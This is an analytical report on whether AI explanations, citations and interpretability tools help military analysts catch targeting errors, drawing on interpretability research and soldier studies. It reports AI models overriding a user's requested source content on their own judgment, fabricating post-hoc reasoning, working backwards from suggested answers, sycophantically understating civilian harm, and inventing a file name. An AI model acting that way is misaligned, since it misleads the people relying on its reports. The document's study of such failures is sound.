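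A model's reasoning can also look responsible while its output departs from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source text when a user asks them to. On one set of texts, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. Someone reading only the reasoning would see a sensible concern and might not realise that the user had asked for the source's content as it stood. Enemy statements often contain misinformation, and an analyst who asks for a summary of one needs to know what is in it.

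### Justifications requested afterwards

When the analyst asks why the model recommended the compound, the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation. That continuation does not have to describe the calculation that produced the recommendation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example from arithmetic in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and then how it had arrived at 95. Its explanation was the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But when they traced the calculation inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum as near 92 and another that calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned one process for doing sums and another for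 explaining them, the second by imitating explanations in its training data.

If models had special access to their own workings, they should predict their own behaviour better than another model can. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* by training two small models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own output, and whether it would change the other model's. The other model's predictions were as accurate as the model's own. Earlier experiments with planted hints gave mixed results, so the question is still open. But on this evidence, asking a model why it recommended a site may be no better than asking a different model that has been given the conversation.

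A model's stated reasons can still help predict its decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined how four models justified deployment decisions. Where a model had appealed to expected value, researchers changed the case and checked whether the decision flipped as that reason predicted. It flipped in 59% of cases for OpenAI's o3, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But between 92% and 100% of the deployment rationales appealed to expected value, so they did little to distinguish one case from another. A military brief that justified every site by "high operational value" would likewise do little to distinguish one site from another. The models' explanations also omitted some factors that substantially changed their decisions.

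A model may also give an operator no explanation of its recommendation. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 gave an answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts designed to elicit it. None of the other five models declined. The researchers created the category for these refusals after reading GPT-5's responses, which may partly explain its extreme score.

### Citations to source documents

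A citation is useful because it gives the analyst something to check outside the model, but it can be correct without being faithful. It is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model used that document to produce the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Germany from information stored in its weights, then cites a document that happens to agree.

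Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model can be made to change its citations. They gave a model five passages and a question, and the model answered with one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still among the five passages.

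The citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%) on one set of questions based on Wikipedia. The figures were 14.8% and 9.1% on two others, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, the model cited those passages for those sentences only in a handful of answers that repeated themselves. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

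These models were small, and larger ones may cite more reliably. But a citation that doesn't change during the test may still be unfaithful, because the test catches only citations that respond to matching words. In the compound example, the phrase "ammunition depot" could lead the model to cite any report that contains it, even one that mentions the depot only in passing. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such citations can make an answer seem more credible than it is.

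Correctness matters more than faithfulness for the analyst's immediate purpose. If a cited report is recent and reliable and supports the statement, the statement is well founded whether or not the model used the report. Faithfulness matters when the report turns out to be wrong, because someone then has to find out whether the recommendation depended on it.

### Reading the model's internal activations

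Researchers can also look for reasons in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way from one word to the next. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each helps represent many concepts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, each active on only a small share of texts. They labelled a feature by reading the texts that activated it, so one might be labelled "Texas" and another "state capitals".

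They then used a method called circuit tracing. A program calculates how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, discards the weak connections and draws the rest as a graph. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features. The model's answer changed to Sacramento.

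The same method can reveal a false chain of thought. The researchers asked the model for a cosine it can't calculate directly and suggested an answer. The written reasoning looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate number that would produce it. An auditor would want to run the same check on a targeting recommendation that matches a commander's earlier opinion suspiciously closely.

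That is a long way off. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also contains error nodes, which represent the difference between the substitute model and the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they give some indication of how incomplete the graph is. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, whereas an intelligence folder may contain thousands of pages.

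Two of the gaps are especially relevant to the compound. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, and these determine what information the model draws from earlier parts of the text, so the method can't explain why the model drew on the database entry more than on the drone report. It is also poor at explaining why a feature stayed inactive, so it may not be able to tell an auditor why nothing in the model responded to the age of the entry.

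Later work has dealt with some of these problems. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to interpret the graphs automatically, which its developers consider necessary for practical use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations, but describes its explanations as incomplete. Its graphs show how strongly one part influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone.

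Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In one test, investigators looked for a motive that researchers had trained into a model. They found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as phrases that were not in the input text, and the tool generates hundreds of words or word pieces for every activation. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means.

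Karvonen and colleagues tested this tool and two others on naturally occurring behaviour. Another AI model had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the output. It predicted no better with any of the three tools than from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the output. The experiment excluded methods that alter activations, as circuit tracing does in its checks, so its results aren't evidence against them. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give their customers.

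### Finding the stale record

Editing the prompt and running the model again requires no such access. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. It collects 30 responses to a prompt, picks out something unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Each investigation cost about one to two dollars.

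The analyst can test the compound recommendation in the same way, by removing one report at a time and running the model 20 times. The results might look like this:

| Reports in the folder | Runs that recommend the compound |
|---|---|
| All three | 19 of 20 |
| Without the drone report | 18 of 20 |
| Without the intercepted call | 16 of 20 |
| Without the database entry | 2 of 20 |

The recommendation depends almost entirely on the database entry. The entry may still be correct, but the analyst now knows which of the three reports to check first.

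The test can fail if the reports share an origin. Suppose the drone crew looked up the compound in the database before writing their report and described "lorries arriving at the ammunition depot". With the database entry removed, the model would still read that the compound is a depot, and might recommend it in 17 of 20 runs. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the recommendation had independent support. The analyst would find the problem by opening the drone report and asking how the crew identified the compound.

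The analyst can find the fault most directly by opening the database entry and checking when somebody last confirmed what the building was. The citation might instead give the day the software retrieved the entry, which could be this morning. Once the analyst finds that the last confirmation was six years ago, a recent photograph or a call to the office that keeps the list of aid sites could settle the question.

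A developer can also replace the old date with last week's. If the model still recommends the compound in 19 of 20 runs, the age of the entry had little or no effect on the output. The same fault could affect recommendations about every other site in the database.

Asking the model why it recommended the compound would not expose the fault. It would probably answer that the database lists the site as an ammunition depot and that the lorries and the call fit this description. That answer would be true, and in this case it may even be a faithful account of what influenced the output. The error lies outside the model, as with the building's outdated database label in the Shapley example. Tracing the model's activations would not expose the error either, since they would presumably represent an ammunition depot.

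The analyst could ask instead when somebody last confirmed the entry. If the date was in the text given to the model, the answer may well be right, and the analyst can verify it. But the software may have dropped the date when it assembled the folder, or the instructions may give the model nowhere to state doubts. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model invented a file name because its instructions ended with a rule to write "NO other text". Without that rule, the model reported that the file was missing. A briefing template with room only for a site, a reason and three sources could suppress a warning in the same way.

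A second model is also an unreliable check if it sees only the first model's argument. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that grade others' answers. Plausible explanations made all of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept an answer. A second model would be more useful if it received the three original reports, with their dates, and was asked to find reasons why the compound might be something else.

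### Safety analyses of military decision support

Studies of military decision-support systems identified some of these risks before the war with Iran. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that language models fabricate justifications that match what users expect, and cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. They advise commanders to ask whether a system has a well-defined task, whether its data support its conclusions, and how operators will understand its output. Some companies have demonstrated an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to drones. Probasco and colleagues are wary of it because nobody can test it thoroughly for every task.

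They also suggest that, instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, so that the commander knows what the figure is based on. For the compound, the equivalent would be "listed as an ammunition depot six years ago, not confirmed since; lorries seen at night". An operator could spot the weakness in that description without knowing anything about the model.

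Their five recommendations all concern people. Commanders should set conditions for using a system and withdraw it when circumstances change. Operators should train and qualify on it, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions. Units should renew their certification regularly, appoint an AI safety officer, and document errors and harm. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from a Georgetown University research centre, repeats this list almost unchanged.

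*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways that discusses the use of such systems in Iran, lists outdated data and sycophancy among the causes of misidentification. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce what its user wants to hear. A sycophantic system might understate the expected civilian harm from a strike that its operators are keen to carry out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve written reasoning and logs, make a named person accountable for each engagement, and have operators review every AI-generated target carefully. They also suggest that the Pentagon could require suppliers to provide faithful, readable reasoning.

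The model's reasoning is worth keeping because, in Young's experiments, it contained traces of the hint far more often than the answers did. A requirement that the reasoning be faithful is harder to enforce, because researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. A buyer could instead specify a test in which its own staff plant outdated entries and confident opinions in sample folders, then count how often these change the recommendation and how often the output mentions them.

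Other analysts doubt that better explanations would fix the main problem. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that the primary failure is not technological. In their account, armed forces formally keep a human in the loop, but incentives, automation bias, opaque systems and political resistance to accountability weaken that person's control. A July 2026 CSET report nevertheless recommends using AI-enabled systems in command centres during real operations, partly so that users can give software engineers feedback. These positions are compatible if the feedback includes errors such as the food store beside the canal, which an operator can report only after opening the database entry.

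## Do explanations help soldiers catch the machine's errors?

An operator who checks a machine's output can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without adequate checking. An operator with this bias might see the label "missile launcher" on a bus and approve it without studying the picture, which psychologists call an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the software misses a real launcher and the operator, relying on the software, doesn't look for one. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's advice more than the same advice from a person. It can lead an operator to dismiss a correct warning that the vehicle is a bus.

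Trusting a machine too much or too little can kill civilians, and it isn't always clear afterwards which happened. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Wood cites another account, in which overconfidence in the system and a poor interface led to the shootdown. The accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the system too little or too much.

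An explanation helps with errors only if it leads operators to accept more correct outputs or fewer wrong ones, without making them worse at the other. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only raised their trust.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The aim was to let users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions a user might ask, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Answering several of these requires a prediction of the system's behaviour, which an explanation of one output may not provide.

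In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe how the teams worked on models that were easier to explain and on ways to display the explanations, and how the programme also funded research on the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence* names two test areas, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Both matter to armed forces, and they call for different kinds of machine learning. Intelligence analysis needs a system that classifies data, while an autonomous system learns by trial and error how to act in simulated missions.

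The user studies had mixed results. Users generally preferred decisions that came with an explanation, and some teams found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong. But explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. One team compared four arrangements of two types of explanation, heat maps and displays of the reward the system expected from its actions. Some arrangements had clear strengths, but none was best overall.

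### Explanations and wrong advice

A preference for explanations is weak evidence that they improve decisions. In *Explain to Decide*, a review of the field, Rogha (2023) notes that researchers had paid more attention to models and explanation methods than to how explanations affect the joint performance of people and AI.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) measured that performance directly in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, recruited 300 people online and gave each 50 descriptions of real individuals. Half of the participants judged whether each individual had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years. Across both tasks, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw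 the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule listing the facts, such as a person's education and working hours, that were enough to determine the AI's prediction almost regardless of the other facts.

On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its predictions did better than people who worked alone. On the reoffending task, where it was right about 69% of the time, the predictions made no significant difference. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on either task. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors, but explanations didn't significantly change this ability. Of the 100 people who saw only predictions, 10 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw explanations.

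On the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations did clearly better than people with no AI at all. Without a third group that saw only the predictions, the researchers would have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions. Claims about a military product deserve the same scrutiny, because a supplier can easily test predictions and explanations together against unaided soldiers.

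The result was probably disappointing because the rule identified the facts that had produced the prediction, and participants could already see those facts. To judge whether the facts justified the prediction, they had to rely on what they knew about incomes or crime. In the submarine scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the heat map helped because the officer recognised a fishing harpoon. An officer who mistook the harpoon for a weapon would have had one more reason to believe the wrong label.

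Explanations can also make errors worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the designs that best reduce automation bias get users to think critically about the output and check it independently.

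Accuracy has a similar side effect. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose one system produces 100 wrong outputs in 1,000 and its operators catch 60, so 40 get through. A better system produces only 10, but its operators have stopped expecting errors and catch just one, so 9 get through. The better system is still much safer, but the human check now adds almost no protection.

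### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

None of those experiments involved soldiers choosing targets. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied such decisions in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Before the results were in, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* described the question as whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from an AI, because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more on human analysts.

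*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, says more cautiously that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion to the software and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

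These results challenge the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the machine recommends. They also seem to conflict with reports from Gaza that approvals took about 20 seconds per target, which IBTimes UK repeated in *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong.

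But the reported outcome is approval, and neither Shereshevsky's account nor the abstract gives the share of wrong recommendations that participants caught. More approval is an improvement only when the recommendation is right. To see how much this matters, suppose that soldiers assess 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right ones approved (of 80) | Wrong ones approved (of 20) | All approvals |
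|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| With explanations that expose errors | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| With explanations that only persuade | 60 | 16 | 76 |

Approvals rise from 64 to 76 in both cases, but the explanations halve the number of mistaken strikes in one and double it in the other. An experiment can distinguish the two cases only if the researchers plant errors in the machine's recommendations and report results separately for right and wrong ones.

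The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit. The study compared machine and human sources, so automation bias would have appeared as a greater willingness to approve the machine's targets than the analysts'. By this measure, soldiers who approved 60% of the machine's targets and 70% of the analysts' would count as averse to the machine, even if they had checked none of the targets properly.

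The kind of information the soldiers received also matters. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, soldiers in the second experiment saw three points of source data for each strike. Such data describes the target, so a soldier can weigh it without knowing how the software works. It is more like the dated reports on the walled compound by the canal than a heat map. The same summary lists vengefulness towards the adversary, which would be a poor reason to approve any target, among the factors that raised approval.

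Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for research into when soldiers rely on AI more or less.

### West Point cadets and members of the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a task with planted errors. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, the public sample included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

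Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, each within 7 or 10 seconds and with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having completed extensive testing and training for the task or as still going through it.

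Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

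Even the cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve on pictures they could check for themselves. The difference between the groups is large, but its cause is uncertain. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, when guessing between two answers would give 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when people had been exposed to much more AI, and more of them studied science or engineering. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but accept that their experiment can't prove it.

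Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, far more than automation bias. They count a trial as aversion if the advice was correct and the participant didn't switch to it. The 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public trials are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to include cases in which the participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. Nobody rejected advice in these cases, which were probably common, since the cadets were mostly right in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

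The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. Neither testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect on the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the statement about testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real unit, where a good test record predicts good advice. In the experiment, however, the statement was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets would presumably have responded just as much to a supplier's false assurance.

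The study gave participants no explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants always made their own identification before receiving advice. That order may have protected them from the adviser's errors, whereas an operator of a system like Maven sees the yellow box before forming an opinion of the object inside it.

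### Australian trainee officers

The Australian study comes closer to that situation, because its participants saw the machine's labels while deciding. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner who controls a remote weapon and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of an unknown person with an object such as a rifle or a camera. The trainees could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking, but only after identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels like those an AI would produce, and some had wrong ones.

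The labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, whether they were correct or wrong. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which they say may have led some to ignore the labels altogether.

Wrong labels did no measurable harm, but the trainees' own judgement left a lot of room for improvement. In the clips with a rifle or a camera, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, a total of z means the probability of a correct decision is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the higher-resolution clips, with the other factors at their average, the total is 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56 for a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88 for a camera, which gives probabilities of about 93% and 29%. At those rates,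 the trainees would have shot most of the people who were holding cameras, and a correct label did not detectably prevent it.

The study could also have missed a moderate effect, because its 972 decisions were split between two settings and several factors. It tested labels such as "camera", which give the gunner only the software's conclusion. An explanation such as "lens visible, no barrel or stock" might have drawn attention to something the gunner had overlooked, but nobody tested that.

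### Training with one system

Wood thinks explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, and would expect little from such additions. The husky experiment fits this view, because the people who noticed the snow were judging whether to trust the classifier as a whole, as a developer or tester would. In Alufaisan's experiment, where people had to decide one case at a time, explanations did not help.

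Wood bases his model for safe use in the field on the handler of a combat dog. An animal psychologist may know why dogs behave as they do, but the handler is better at predicting what one particular dog will do next. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has six kinds of sniffing. One means that he wants to find a patch of grass, and another that he has detected food and should go on the lead at once. Wood could describe the second as faster and more frantic, but a stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with. On this view, an explanation is little use to someone who doesn't know how the system normally behaves. Wood therefore wants dedicated handlers who train with one system, or a small group of linked systems, from development to deployment.

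Explanations could undermine this arrangement. If every system provides them, commanders may assume that anyone with general training can operate any system. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out subtle factors that a handler would have learned to notice, and one that includes them may require a computer scientist to interpret it. An armed force might also treat explainability as a formality and field a system because it can produce explanations, even if none of its users can tell good ones from bad. Operators who have seen a system perform well many times may come to read its explanations as justifications and so fail to notice a flawed one.

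The comparison with dogs has limits. Unlike a dog, a detector can change overnight when a software update gives it new weights, and Palantir replaced the language model inside Maven in the middle of a war. Operators' familiarity with the old version may then mislead them. Maven also has too many users for each to have trained alongside it from the start. Above all, people learn to predict a dog because they see what it does and whether it was right, while an operator who approves a target from a distant headquarters may never find out what was in the building. Practice on planted errors could replace some of this experience, but only if it covered the kinds of error that the system makes in the field.

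The West Point results are also in slight tension with Wood's insistence on experience with one particular system. The cadets had only general training and a few practice rounds, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Familiarity with the adviser's typical errors might still have helped them much more, so the results don't refute Wood. The cadets could not learn such errors here because the adviser's mistakes were random.

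### The case for explaining to operators

Others see explainability as essential for the people who use the systems. *Managing Expectations*, a brief from the Indian think tank ORF, calls explainable systems necessary in the military and links them to hopes for smaller margins of error. Sullivan argues in a Lieber Institute article that armed forces should make explainability a higher priority.

A practical argument also supports this side. Wood's handler knows when the system tends to fail, but has to accept or reject each target individually. If the handler knows from experience that the detector is unreliable at dusk, that is a reason to doubt every box it draws then, including the correct ones. To tell which boxes are correct, the handler needs information about each one, which general experience with the system can't supply.

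Aversion strengthens the argument, because if Israeli soldiers are reluctant to act on a machine's information, they may also be reluctant to believe its report that a building is a school. An explanation that shows them playground markings and a recent photograph could prevent a strike that a label alone would not. The experiment concerned approval of strikes, so it is unclear whether soldiers are equally averse to a machine's warnings.

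Much of the disagreement comes from using "explanation" to mean different things. The explanations that failed to help in Alufaisan's experiment described what produced the model's output, whereas the detail that closed the gap in the Israeli experiment seems to have been about the target. Wood's criticism applies mainly to explanations of the system's reasoning, while Sullivan's commander needs to know what a recommendation is based on, including the source and age of the data. An operator can use a photograph marked with its date without understanding neural networks, but that does not settle how to present the photograph so that operators weigh it instead of merely accepting it.

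### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), computer scientist Tim Miller argues that a system that recommends something and then explains it leaves the user to accept or reject a conclusion, and does little to support the user's own reasoning. Miller proposes that the system instead offer evidence for and against the hypotheses the user is considering, without necessarily recommending any of them.

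For the walled compound by the canal, a conventional system would recommend an ammunition depot and cite the three reports in support. An analyst using Miller's approach would ask how well the evidence fits a depot and how well it fits something else, such as a food store. One way to answer is to calculate, for each piece of evidence,

ratio = P(evidence if depot) / P(evidence if food store)

A ratio above 1 favours the depot, a ratio below 1 favours the food store, and a ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly distinguishes them. With invented probabilities, the analyst might see this:

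| Evidence | If a depot | If a food store | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries arrive at night | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Officer mentions a delivery to "the store by the canal" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Database lists a depot | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Recent photograph shows no guards or blast walls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start and the pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios can be multiplied. The first three give 1.2 × 1.5 × 3 = 5.4, so a depot is 5.4 times as likely as a food store. The photograph reduces this to 1.35, close to even. A system that only had to justify its recommendation could have listed the first three items truthfully and left out the photograph. The table also shows that the lorries, which sound suspicious in a brief, are almost as likely at a food store as at a depot.

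Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), using the logarithm of such ratios to measure the weight of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with this approach than with recommendations, or with explanations alone, and relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it would have helped. The participants were not soldiers and their decisions did not involve targets, so the result is a reason to run the experiment with military personnel, including planted errors, before anyone builds a targeting system this way.

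The approach depends on somebody thinking of the right alternative. If the analyst compares an ammunition depot only with a barracks, all the evidence may point to a military site, and the analyst never considers the food store. Software could reduce this risk by always including a protected site among the hypotheses, much as Preece and Cerutti's third layer of explanation includes the alternatives that the system considered. The approach also depends on sound probabilities. Using a ratio of 3 for the database entry requires knowing how often such entries are wrong after six years. If the system treats the entry as current and uses a ratio of 30, the evidence favours a depot by 13.5 to 1 even with the photograph, and the analyst is again relying on a record that nobody has checked.

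## What do combat conditions take away from an explanation?

To compare a depot with a food store, an analyst needs time, a recent photograph and a working link to the office that lists aid sites. In combat, any of these may be missing. Preece and Cerutti write that AI is harder to use in military operations because situations change quickly, there is little real training data, sensor readings are noisy or wrong, and enemies try to deceive the algorithms. They also expect soldiers to work with weak connections and little computing power.

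### Time

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this figure at a briefing transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. One team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each.

Other official figures work out to a slower pace. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that AI helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or one every 173 seconds. By the fourth week the total had passed 10,000, according to a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, in Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief*. That is about one every 216 seconds over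 25 days.

Teams can review targets in parallel, and Caine said that the strikes followed months and in some cases years of planning. The 86 seconds is therefore the time one team would have to recheck each target on the day, not the time anyone actually spent on it. That second look matters most for targets that planners approved long ago, because a building's use may have changed since then.

Some explanations take longer than that to compute. Suppose a recognition model processes a picture in 20 milliseconds, and calculating a gradient takes three times as long:

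| Explanation | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.06 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 1.2 to 18 seconds |
| D-RISE map from 5,000 masked pictures | 100 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 inputs | 5.8 hours |

The D-RISE map would arrive 14 seconds too late. The gradient map is ready almost at once, but it shows only the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, so a tight deadline favours a method that gives a narrower explanation.

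More processors can solve this part of the problem. Ten would cut the 100 seconds to 10, and the software could prepare every map overnight for targets chosen in advance. Checking is harder to speed up because somebody has to look at the highlighted roof, decide whether it carries a launch tube, and find out when anyone last confirmed the database entry, which might take a ten-minute phone call.

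In the fictional strike Airwars describes, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a man's risk score. The software displays the reasons for the score, including his social media posts and phone contacts. The analyst doesn't have time to verify the machine translation of the posts, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score.

### Twenty seconds per target

The shortest reported reviews come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an Israeli system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, or to examine the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man. An officer quoted in Opinio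 Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) did dozens of these reviews a day and said they had "zero added value as a human".

The Israeli military (IDF) replied to the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The IDF did not say in its reply how long a review takes.

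Both accounts could be accurate, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe their practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them partly consistent and asks whether analysts vet a target again before passing it to the team that handles the strike. If they do, the 20 seconds covered only one step of the vetting. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of approvals within seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, though it notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

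Even if the officers' account is right, lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. Three dozen reviews of 20 seconds take 12 minutes, which leaves most of a working day. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to supply more targets. Under that pressure, and with no duty to check the system's reasons, officers might well have ignored an explanation printed beside each name.

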